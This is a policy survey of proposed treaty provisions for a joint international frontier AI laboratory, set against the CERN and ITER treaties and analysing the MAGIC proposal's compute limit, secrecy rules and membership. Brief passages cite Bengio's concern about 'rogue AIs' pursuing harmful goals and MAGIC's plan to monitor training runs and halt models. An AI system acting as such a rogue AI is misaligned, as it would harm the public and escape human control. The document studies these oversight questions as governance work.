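# Proposed treaty provisions for a joint international frontier AI laboratory

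## What a joint AI laboratory is and where the idea came from

A joint AI laboratory is a research or development facility that several states set up, fund and govern together under an agreement. Scientists, think tanks and campaign groups have published plans for one since 2017, many of them modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The plans are less alike than the comparison with CERN suggests. In some, the laboratory would only study how to keep advanced AI reliable and under control. In others, it would build the most advanced AI in the world, and private companies would have to stop trying to do so. The plans differ most clearly in their founding clauses, the treaty articles, statutes or passages that create the laboratory and fix its powers.

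### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some plans define these terms differently. If a laboratory has the sole right to build AGI, the definition of AGI determines which systems no one else may build.

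Drafters who want something easier to measure usually turn to training compute, the total computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals published since 2023 and found that most of them regulate models above some level of training compute. More compute tends to produce more capable models, and the chips that supply it are physical goods from a concentrated industry, which inspectors can find and count. The European Union's AI Act already uses a compute threshold, treating general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less computation, so most drafters provide for regular revision of the threshold.

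A treaty could go further and impose a compute cap, a legal limit on the training compute of any single model. Some proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, including the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), set a threshold above which only a central international institution may develop models. Under such a scheme, the joint laboratory is the only developer exempt from the cap.

Today a handful of companies build frontier AI systems. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* that university researchers invented nearly all the core techniques of AI, but that by 2024 no university could build a frontier system. They estimated that companies had more than a thousand times as much computing power as universities and found that industry's models were fifty times larger. Companies' data and well-paid specialists widen the gap further.

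Those who want states to step in have different reasons. Scholefield and colleagues report a worry that, without cooperation, competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) urges bridge powers, mid-sized economies with real AI capacity that could build frontier models only by pooling it, to act before they become more dependent on the two leading AI powers. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, similarly complains in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* that Europe lacks trustworthy AI capabilities of its own. Chatham House, the London policy institute, records a third motive, which is to supply public goods such as safety benchmarks and auditing tools that profit-seeking firms may underprovide. The term "CERN for AI" can therefore describe a laboratory meant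 to confine frontier development, which someone who fears a race will want, or one meant to catch up quickly, which someone who fears dependence will want.

### From a reading machine to a defence against rogue AI

The comparison with CERN goes back at least to July 2017, when the cognitive scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus published an opinion piece in the *New York Times*, *Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here's How to Move It Forward*. Marcus argued that neither existing way of funding AI research would succeed. He thought academic laboratories were too small, because a machine that could really read would need advances in language processing, knowledge representation and inference, each a lifetime's work for a university group. Corporate laboratories had the resources but spent them on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. He envied CERN, which had thousands of scientists,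 billions of dollars and a habit of sharing results, and he proposed an international mission to teach machines to read.

The exact phrase "CERN for AI" does not appear in Marcus's text as Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted it, and he proposed no founding terms such as member states, a budget or a legal form. His point about universities held up, but his prediction that corporate research was unlikely to yield major breakthroughs was wrong. He gave OpenAI, which then had about fifty people, as an example of an effort too small to matter, and it went on to release ChatGPT and GPT-4.

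European researchers used the phrase "CERN for AI" to mean a regional laboratory. Stix (2021), a survey of the European Union's AI policy, listed it as one of three prominent proposals for a European AI laboratory, alongside ELLIS, a planned European laboratory for machine learning, and CLAIRE, a confederation of existing AI laboratories. The aim was to make Europe competitive and keep talented researchers from leaving.

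The first detailed plan in this history came from the United States. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, recommended that the United States and its allies establish a Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI). At Stanford University in May 2022, Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues developed the recommendation into a blueprint, *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*. It proposed an institute inside an established American research university, with its own laboratory, fellowships and conferences. The United States would pay the start-up costs, and "like-minded" governments would share the later ones.

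Zhang and colleagues compared three American legal models for MAIRI. A federally funded research and development centre, the form of several US national laboratories, offers stable funding but takes a long time to set up. A binational foundation funded by an endowment can start quickly, but its income may lag behind research costs, and the government has little say over its schedule. They chose the third model, a cooperative agreement with the National Science Foundation, which is a contract under which the agency funds a centre and stays closely involved without owning it. MAIRI would therefore have depended on an American funding agreement, alongside a founding agreement among the member governments. Zhang and colleagues cited CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which cost an estimated $4.75 billion, as an example of a larger project than they envisaged.

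Marcus had thought companies too timid to attempt general intelligence, but by 2023 the new worry was that they were attempting it too fast. In April of that year Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, published an essay in the *Financial Times*. According to the summary in Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he urged companies to collaborate instead of competing, to spend more on alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and to accept some government oversight. Hogarth later chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, and Chatham House counts him among the advocates of an international research institution. He sees it as a controlled, centralised setting for safer research without a profit motive. Around the same time, OpenAI's leaders suggested a government-founded project that existing efforts might join, and Lewis Ho and colleagues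 included joint research bodies among their models for international AI institutions.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposed several laboratories instead of one. His *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) describes a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in a group of democracies, funded mostly by governments. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool computing resources. The laboratories' single mission would be to defend humanity against "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. The rules would forbid members to use the results for military or economic dominance.

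Bengio wants many laboratories to avoid a single point of failure. If one member state ceased to be a democracy, or one laboratory lost control of a system, the others would have AI of comparable power and could restore a balance. This argument depends on the laboratories sharing their advances with one another. Bengio wants them to do so but to keep much of the work secret from everyone else, because published defences would help an attacker. Marcus, by contrast, had admired CERN for its openness. Bengio's defensive systems would also have to be more intelligent than the rogue ones they oppose, so even a purely protective network would have to work at or near the frontier.

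Chatham House sees some advantages for an AI institute over CERN. Data centres consist of modular chips and servers, so a new institute could grow faster than a collider that took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers a decade to build. But CERN owns the machine its researchers need. An AI institute confined to safety research would probably not control the most capable models, and would have to rely on companies for access and information they have commercial reasons to withhold. CERN also concentrates on fundamental physics, whereas some harms of AI appear only when people use a particular application. Access seems the most serious of these problems, and it is one reason some later plans would let the laboratory build frontier models itself.

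### Treaties, blueprints and essays

A few legal terms recur in the plans, and the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains most of them. A treaty is a written agreement between states, whatever its title, that is governed by international law and intended to create binding rights and duties. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the detail to later protocols. A protocol, in this sense, is a separate agreement that contains specific obligations and that states join individually. The standard example is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, under which states adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later.

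A treaty enters into force when it becomes binding, usually once a set number of states have ratified it, meaning they have given their final consent. Some treaties also require ratification by particular kinds of state. If the treaty for a joint laboratory required both American and Chinese ratification, either country could prevent the laboratory from opening.

The published material falls into three groups. A few authors have written draft articles, numbered provisions that negotiators could in principle amend line by line. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which includes a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, takes the form of a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also proposes an agreement, but it centres on halting dangerous advances until development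 can proceed without the risks it describes, rather than on a laboratory. Institutional blueprints, such as the Stanford plan and the 2025 blueprint for bridge powers, set out an organisation's purpose, members and funding and leave the legal drafting to governments. Prose plans, such as those of Marcus and Bengio, argue for a laboratory and sketch its features in an essay.

Most of the "clauses" in this literature are descriptions by researchers and campaigners. They have no legal force, and nobody with the power to commit a state has negotiated them.

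As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have tabled treaty text for a joint frontier AI laboratory, though a confidential draft may exist. The closest public statement on frontier AI came on 22 September 2026. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called that day for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, which would supervise what others build.

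The closest thing to an actual joint laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative, which France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched in Paris on 2 December 2026 with the European Commission's support. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes a nonprofit laboratory in the form of a European company. Its shareholder would be a consortium of states under existing EU law, so the founders need no new treaty. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering support. The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, equivalent to roughly 11,400 chips running continuously. None of the laboratory's announced topics, which include models of the physical world, simulation and tools for science, gives it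 a mandate to build AGI. The launch documents do not specify how the states will divide the computing hours or on what licences the laboratory will release its models.

### Six questions for a founding clause

Texts as unlike as an essay and a draft treaty become comparable if a reader puts the same questions to each:

1. Mandate: may the laboratory build frontier systems, or only study them?
2. Membership: which states may join, and who decides?
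3. Staffing: who works there, and who hires and vets them?
4. Compute: how much hardware does the laboratory get, and from whom?
5. Timetable: when does it open, and what has to happen first?
6. Companies: do private developers carry on as before, supply the laboratory, join it or close?

A matter counts as undefined if two parties could sign the text in good faith and still disagree about it. Even a numerical limit can leave a matter undefined. Scholefield and colleagues note a dispute over whether a limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP covers only a model's initial training or also later refinement and the computation it uses in operation, so two governments could ratify the same number and mean different limits. A loosely worded matter can still count as defined if the text names a body to settle it and a rule by which that body votes.

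The Stanford plan shows how the questions work on a fairly detailed document.

| Question | Answer in the plan for MAIRI |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Basic and applied AI research, and research on AI governance |
| Membership | The United States and like-minded governments that accept a founding agreement and contribute money or resources |
| Staffing | The host university hires permanent staff; member states also send researchers, subject to disclosure and screening |
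| Compute | Commercial cloud services at first, shared hardware later |
| Timetable | American start-up funding, then an agreement with a few close partners, then further members |
| Companies | Possible research partners, alongside universities and civil society groups |

Every row has an entry, but many details remain undecided. The passage on shared hardware doesn't give its size or a date. Zhang and colleagues do specify that the US government would pick the first partners, and they mention nine countries with which it already works closely, though they add that the list is not a recommendation. A governing body of the members would decide on later admissions, under policies the members have yet to agree on. Two members could both accept the word "like-minded" and still disagree about whether it covers India, with which the United States already runs a joint science fund.

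## What the treaties behind CERN and ITER specify

Two treaties, the CERN Convention of 1953 and the ITER Agreement of 2006, created the laboratories that AI proposals cite most often. The ITER Agreement set up an organisation to build an experimental fusion reactor at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France. Governments negotiated both treaties line by line, ratified them and funded the laboratories, so they show how much detail a working founding clause contains.

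### The CERN Convention

The UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960) gives the original wording of the CERN treaty. Article II sets a narrow mandate. CERN may do nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and work essentially related to it. It must have "no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The article also specifies two accelerators, a proton synchrotron for energies above ten billion electronvolts and a smaller synchro-cyclotron for about 600 million, so governments that signed knew which machines they were paying for. Any supplementary programme needed the approval of two-thirds of all the members.

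CERN still applies both restrictions. According to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), about 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries carry out most of the projects there. Countries that sign cooperation agreements with CERN promise to use the results only for non-military purposes. CERN works with some establishments that also do military research, but it insists that all its own research be published open access.

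Under Article III, states could become members by right if they had joined a preparatory agreement of February 1952, or had contributed to the council that planned the laboratory and taken part in its work. Any other state needed the unanimous consent of the existing members. States that joined after 1954 also had to make a special payment towards equipment already bought, which reduced the other members' contributions. A government therefore saved little by letting others take the early financial risk. Members had to help scientists and technical information move between countries, but could withhold information if they judged that disclosing it would harm their security.

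Each CERN member state has one vote in the Council, the governing body. A simple majority of members present and voting decides most matters, but the Convention requires two-thirds of all members for some decisions, such as appointing the Director or creating subordinate bodies. A state loses its vote if its arrears exceed the contributions it owes for the current year and the year before.

This arrangement favoured small countries. Under the contribution scale, France and the United Kingdom were each to pay 23.84 per cent of the budget, West Germany 17.70 per cent and Greece 0.97 per cent. The seven smallest contributors among the twelve listed states would together have paid less than a fifth of the budget, yet they could have outvoted the other five on its size. The members later tightened this rule, and the amended text of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization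 for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires two-thirds of the members present and voting to approve the budget.

From 1957 the Council was to revise the scale of contributions every three years on the basis of national income. No state had to pay more than 25 per cent of the cost of the basic programme. The limit was 30 per cent for the start-up period to the end of 1954, presumably because some states might not yet have ratified and the others would have to cover their shares. The 1971 amendments replaced the fixed limit with one that the Council may set for each programme. A joint AI laboratory in which one country supplied most of the money or hardware would have exceeded the original limit.

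Under Article VI of the CERN Convention, the Director and staff may not seek or take instructions from any government, and members promise not to try to influence them. The Council appoints the Director. It also appoints other staff on the Director's recommendation, although it may delegate this power. The Convention contains no national quotas for posts and no procedure for security vetting.

The treaty could enter into force only after seven states had ratified it, including Switzerland as the host, and their shares added up to at least 75 per cent of the scale of contributions. Switzerland was the only state that could block the treaty alone, though France and the United Kingdom had large enough shares to block it together. Members could leave after seven years, and the organisation would dissolve if membership fell below five.

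The Convention has no clause on the role of companies, the last of the six questions. The nearest provision lets the Director accept gifts whose conditions fit CERN's purposes.

### The ITER Agreement

ITER has the more commercial purpose of showing that fusion can work as a source of energy. Its members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, ties the project to an engineering design that some of the members had already completed together.

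ITER's members contribute mostly in kind. Each sets up a domestic agency to supply components, and also provides cash and staff on loan from national institutions. ITER's *Plant Description Document* (2001) already based its cost estimates on parties delivering whole systems instead of money. Euratom bears five-elevenths of the construction cost, about 45 per cent, and each of the other six members bears one-eleventh. Contributing in kind gives every member's industry experience of building part of a reactor, but it also leaves the central organisation dependent on seven procurement systems that it does not control.

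Votes in the ITER Council reflect contributions, so Euratom has the greatest weight. But the Council must be unanimous on the most important decisions, including the total budget, the division of costs, the choice of Director-General and the admission of new members. ITER staff have the same duty of independence as CERN staff. Unlike the CERN Convention, the ITER Agreement directs the organisation to take account of contributions when it distributes posts among members.

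Staff posts were also part of the negotiations over where to build the reactor, which Euratom and Japan both wanted to host. Under a *Joint Paper* on the roles of host and non-host, the host would transfer some procurement and give up part of its staff allocation, keeping 40 per cent of the posts while the non-host got 20 per cent. The parties chose the French site in June 2005.

An annex to the ITER agreement lists the host's duties. Euratom must provide the land free of charge, roads that can carry very large components from the port of Marseille, and a power supply of up to 500 megawatts for pulsed loads and 120 megawatts of continuous power. It must also establish an international school for the children of staff. The organisation must obey French law on nuclear safety and licensing, so the host state keeps regulatory control over a facility that seven parties jointly own.

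ITER's provisions on intellectual property are much longer than anything in the CERN Convention. A member that invents something in the course of the project may own it, but must license it free of charge to the other members for publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, the member must offer them licences on terms no worse than those it gives anyone else. Technology that existed before the project, or arose outside it, stays with its owner, subject to licences where the reactor depends on it. Licences to outsiders follow rules that the Council must adopt unanimously. ITER must publish its scientific results, but may first take a reasonable time to secure patents or other protection.

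All material and technology from the project are for peaceful use only. Members may still do as they like with technology they develop independently, and their own export controls continue to apply.

Any party except Euratom may give notice to withdraw from the ITER Agreement once it has been in force for ten years. A party that withdraws still owes its share of the construction cost, and if it leaves while the reactor is operating, it must also help pay for decommissioning.

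### From proposal to working machine

The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed the joint European laboratory that became CERN at a conference in Lausanne in December 1949. UNESCO, the UN body for education and science, took up the idea the next year, and in February 1952 a provisional agreement created a council to plan the laboratory while governments negotiated the permanent treaty. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS 2017) traces ITER to 1985, when the American and Soviet governments agreed to cooperate on an experiment beyond the capacity of any one country.

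| Step | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | December 1949 | 1985 |
| Treaty opened for signature or signed | 1 July 1953 | 21 November 2006 |
| Entry into force | 29 September 1954 | 24 October 2007 |
| First working machine | 1957 (synchro-cyclotron) | Planned for 2034 |
| Main research programme | 1959 (proton synchrotron) | Planned for 2039 (deuterium-tritium fuel) |

Other stages of setting up CERN and ITER took longer than ratification. CERN's treaty entered into force fifteen months after signature. ITER's took eleven months, even though all seven parties had to ratify it, according to the dates in the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006). The ITER parties also signed a separate arrangement to follow the Agreement provisionally from the day of signature, as far as their own laws allowed.

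Design, the choice of site and construction took far longer. At the signing, CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement* reported that the reactor should start operating in 2016 and cost about €5 billion to build over ten years. In 2010 the members moved first plasma, the initial test of the machine, to 2019. In 2016 they moved it to December 2025 and scheduled full operation on deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen the reactor is meant to fuse, for 2035. A 2024 plan dropped the brief early test, so research would begin in 2034 with a more complete machine, and deuterium-tritium operation would begin in 2039.

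That schedule no longer fits the treaty. The Agreement has an initial term of 35 years, ending in 2042, and reserves up to the last five years for shutting down the reactor. Deactivation could therefore begin in 2037, two years before the most important experiments. The Council can extend the term by at most ten years, and only by a unanimous decision at least six years before it expires.

ITER's costs rose with the delays. According to Research Professional News' *Iter to cost Europe €10bn* (2017), the 2001 estimate for all of construction was about €5.9 billion, of which Europe would pay €2.7 billion. By 2010 the European Union had raised the cap on its contribution to €6.6 billion, more than the 2001 estimate for the whole of construction. In 2017 the European Commission expected to pay another €10.3 billion for construction and running costs between 2021 and 2035.

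CERN was quicker partly because its project was less ambitious. Its founders wanted two accelerators based on known principles, and twelve neighbouring countries were to share the cost. ITER's members were trying to build something that had never worked at that scale, from parts made on three continents. The AI plans differ on whether a laboratory would start from nothing or take over existing data centres, and how much either timetable applies to AI would depend on that choice.

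### Whether the comparison holds for AI

A joint AI laboratory would most resemble CERN and ITER in its cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that computing for frontier models is expensive enough for states to share the cost, as they did for CERN's accelerators and ITER's reactor. A joint project might buy a large cluster and possibly build next-generation chip factories. The paper adds that frontier development may be easier to keep safe and secure in one institution than across many, and that a publicly funded body would have different incentives from a company.

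CERN and ITER pooled money for equipment that no company was building, whereas companies already build frontier AI. The two treaties give little guidance on how to deal with those companies. CERN's does not address companies, and ITER's covers them mainly as suppliers and licensees. Neither treaty stops anyone else from building an accelerator or a fusion reactor, so neither provides a precedent for giving the joint laboratory sole rights over frontier AI.

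Publication is a harder problem. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls it a "serious disanalogy" that CERN and ITER have no significant dual-use (both civilian and military) implications. Frontier AI does, and he considers it arguably a vital strategic asset. CERN can let rival states use its results because knowledge of the Higgs boson does not give any of them a weapon. Publishing a frontier model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, would give those states the working system.

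A purely scientific mandate might not avoid this. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that even joint research on AI safety could spread dual-use technology, and recommends careful limits on membership and strong information security. Testing could create the same danger, according to Chatham House, because a central institution may need to be able to copy a company's model to test it properly.

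ITER's rules suit an AI laboratory better than CERN's because they allow delayed publication and restrict what outsiders can license. But they were written to divide commercial benefits among members who trust one another with the technology. Every member receives a research licence to what the others invent in the project. If an AI laboratory included both the United States and China, the same rule would give each country access to the other's advances, which their export controls are meant to prevent.

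The treaties were also written for equipment that would stay relevant for decades. CERN's members named two accelerators in 1953 and still wanted them when they were ready. Adding a second laboratory required amendments, which the Council recommended in December 1967, and the last acceptances did not take effect until January 1971. Three years is a long time in AI, and most drafters want compute thresholds revised regularly, which could not wait for every member to ratify each change.

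Chatham House says starting an international body is arguably harder now than just after the Second World War, because most leading AI developers are in the United States and China. ITER is a partial counterexample, since the United States and the Soviet Union conceived it during the Cold War and China later joined. However, they were cooperating on an energy source that was far from practical use, and the partners took 21 years to sign the treaty.

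Defenders of the analogy have three main replies. The first is to narrow the mandate. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) proposes a safety project on the scale of CERN or ITER that would obtain models through agreements with leading developers. The project would not have to compete with companies or be an intergovernmental body, but the access problem that Chatham House identified would remain.

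In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, proposes a joint project to build AI systems without most of CERN's openness. Companies and countries would first secure their chips and data centres, then agree on a safety plan, and only then combine their efforts to build more powerful systems. The model weights would stay secret, but the organisation's rules and decisions would be open to scrutiny. Outside scientists could study the models on site or through controlled interfaces. Brundage values CERN chiefly as an example of many governments sharing control over one centralised facility. He says he is unsure how to handle military use, which CERN's founders settled in half a sentence. He suggests either separate arms control agreements or a project that includes some defensive military work.

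Other proposals keep the idea of shared investment but follow different models. Belfield prefers to speak of a US-led partnership with allies and companies, and considers jet engines and the satellite consortium Intelsat closer parallels. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* keeps the CERN name but bases its European plan on ARPA, the American agency that funds high-risk research.

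*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a critical essay from 2026, criticises the phrase "CERN for AI" as too loose, among other complaints. It argues that the version most likely to improve safety, a pause followed by a merger of all the leading companies, is politically unrealistic, and that the realistic version, a new laboratory, would struggle to catch up. The essay favours binding limits on dangerous AI, followed by an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its argument depends on the premise that weak enforcement harms safety more than a shortage of research does. If that is true, there is little to copy from CERN or ITER, because neither organisation has any power over outside laboratories.

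## The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution with the right to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from developing it, and MAGIC would have the power over outside laboratories that CERN and ITER lack. The proposal was made in October 2023, shortly before the first international AI Safety Summit in Britain. The paper describes the consortium as exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

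Miotti called MAGIC the "Multilateral" AGI Consortium in *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, an article for *TIME* a few weeks earlier. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a companion paper written for the summit, gives MAGIC further powers and explains the choice of compute limit.

### A monopoly backed by a compute limit

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to have a monopoly because they think that testing an advanced system once it is finished is too late. A system might improve rapidly during training, so someone has to monitor the training and be able to abort it. They conclude that this requires one tightly controlled facility, with a moratorium on advanced development everywhere else.

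They suggest two thresholds, both measured in total training compute. Above the lower "Frontier Threshold", national authorities would monitor and audit a training run and require detailed reports. Above the higher "Horizon Threshold", the moratorium would prohibit the run by default, and only MAGIC could carry it out. The suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is in a separate footnote to the ban, so it belongs to the Horizon Threshold. The Frontier Threshold has no number. *Taking control* has the same two tiers, renamed the danger and moratorium thresholds, and also gives a figure only for the higher one.

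Member governments would enforce the ban by ordering cloud-computing providers to block any larger training run. Hausenloy and colleagues expected this to need no new domestic monitoring, since providers already track the size of their customers' jobs. But a company that trains models in its own data centre has no outside provider to block it, as when xAI trained Grok 4 on its Colossus supercomputer. The paper's longer-term measures would cover such companies better. Members would keep a directory of advanced chips and deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

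The two papers differ on oversight. In the first, the member states verify one another's compliance. In the second, Miotti proposes that MAGIC set and update the limit, certify national regulators and help run an emergency system that could halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. Governments would test the system with regular drills, such as having OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes.

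### What 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid

When the paper appeared, the limit was already below the compute used to train frontier models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released seven months earlier. The largest training run Epoch knows of is Grok 4's, which it estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table compares these and other models with the limit. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B come from Scher and colleagues, and the rest from Epoch.

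| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of MAGIC's limit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 64 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

These estimates are rough. When Epoch has to infer compute from benchmark scores, its method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would still leave GPT-4 far above the limit.

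If applied today, the limit would stop every leading company from training a new frontier model. It would also rule out new models like DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download and are well behind the frontier. By mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and at least 324 that were probably above 10²³, so the number above MAGIC's limit was between the two. The limit is a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold and a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which, as Scholefield and colleagues note, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report.

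A training run of this size is also cheap. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and cost $490 million. One five-hundredth of that is about 490,000 chip-hours and just under $1 million. A thousand H100s could finish the run in about three weeks. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, which in principle could do the same computation in twenty minutes.

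This makes enforcement harder than Hausenloy and colleagues assumed. They cited an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble the computing power for a state-of-the-art model. Far more organisations can raise a million dollars. Scher and colleagues, who propose the same 10²⁴ limit in their draft agreement, would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about three and a half years to reach the limit.

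Better algorithms would push the limit lower still, because Hausenloy and colleagues say that MAGIC should reduce it as smaller models become more capable. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts existing estimates of algorithmic progress at 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, which compounds to between about 6 and 150 times over three years. To hold capability at what 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve in October 2023, the limit would now have to be between about 7 × 10²¹ and 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Hundreds of published models probably exceed even the upper end of that range.

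Miotti gives fairly general reasons for choosing 10²⁴: GPT-4 already scored at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, some experts expected AGI within a few years, and most AI development needs far less compute. These reasons support caution, but they do not favour 10²⁴ over 10²³ or 10²⁵. He also seems to confuse the effects of setting the limit too low and too high. He writes that a limit set too low could allow someone to build AGI outside MAGIC, but a lower limit would forbid more outside development, so that danger comes from a limit set too high.

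*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals, lists 10²⁷ FLOP as the strict limit in a later plan of Miotti's. That is a thousand times MAGIC's figure and about twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4, so it would have permitted every training run that Epoch knows of.

### The order of work

MAGIC would have a mandate to build more capable models, but with conditions on how fast it could do so. Its researchers would begin by experimenting with the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and look for designs that people can interpret and whose abilities have known limits. Their first goal would be a "provably safe" model that matches existing capabilities. If they succeeded, they would slowly make their models more capable. If they could not prove a model safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

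In its discussion of benefits, the paper describes a second sequence, in which MAGIC would start with narrow systems for particular scientific problems, like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. It would release the results, which might include new medicines, after checking that they were safe. General-purpose systems, which could automate a large share of economic work, would follow once MAGIC judged its technology safe enough.

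The two sequences are hard to combine. GPT-4 is a general-purpose model, so matching it safely comes first in one sequence and late in the other. Hausenloy and colleagues may mean that the laboratory would release narrow systems first while it researched general ones internally. A founding clause would need to make this explicit, because a government that joined to get the medicines might object to early work on general systems.

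The MAGIC proposal gives two examples of possible safer designs. "Cognitive emulation" would imitate human-like reasoning so that a system's limits are predictable. The "open agency" model would separate a system's picture of the world from the parts that plan and act. The proposal concedes that there is little empirical evidence for such designs, and that black-box models with more compute would outperform them. Unsafe systems would therefore win in a competitive market, which the proposal gives as another reason for a moratorium.

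Safer designs could also make systems built outside MAGIC more dangerous. If MAGIC learned to get the same performance from a smaller black box, an outside developer could apply the technique to the largest models available and make them much more capable. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from its own member states, whereas CERN has to share its results openly.

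### Staff, secrecy and site

When hiring, MAGIC would consider candidates' expertise in AI, conflicts of interest and security checks, and, as far as possible, international representation. Staff would work in separate compartments so that few people knew the whole of a project. MAGIC would run strict background checks and monitor employees' lifestyles, as nuclear facilities do to identify insider threats. Staff would sign non-disclosure agreements with penalties up to imprisonment, and non-compete clauses would keep them from working on similar AI projects after they left.

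The paper does not specify which country's courts would enforce these contracts. The non-compete clause would add little inside the member states as long as the moratorium held, since MAGIC would be the only lawful employer for frontier work. The clause would matter mainly if a state outside the agreement tried to recruit former staff, but that state would have no obligation to enforce it.

MAGIC's most sensitive computers would have no connection to outside networks, and guards, cameras and biometric locks would protect the building. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep a secret, but Soviet spies inside the project passed details of the bomb's design to Moscow.

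The site should be secure and politically neutral. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest somewhere like Singapore, which has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the United States and China. Their fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They accept that one central laboratory could be inefficient and that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They add that researchers would not all need to move to one place, because they could work remotely. Remote work does not fit well with machines that have no internet connection. A network would also mean more sites to guard, and Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that it would reduce security and control.

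### Members and what they would receive

The United States and China could champion the treaty with an initial coalition of supporters, but the founders would have to promise early and credibly that every other country could join. Hausenloy and colleagues would admit many states to the moratorium, because it works better the more countries observe it, but few to the most advanced research, because secrecy is easier with fewer people in the laboratory. A government could therefore give up frontier AI at home without having any of its scientists in MAGIC.

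In return, a member would get a share of the benefits and, if the plan worked, a safer world. Scientific results are easy to share because an extra copy costs almost nothing. Profits from general-purpose systems are harder to share because one member's share reduces another's. The paper calls for an equitable mechanism to distribute these profits but does not describe one.

The paper cites the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, as a precedent for this bargain. Industry had a substitute for those chemicals, but MAGIC's members would have to accept a ban before anyone had a safe alternative to the banned systems. The paper acknowledges this when it discusses the evidence for safer designs.

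### Terms the paper leaves unwritten

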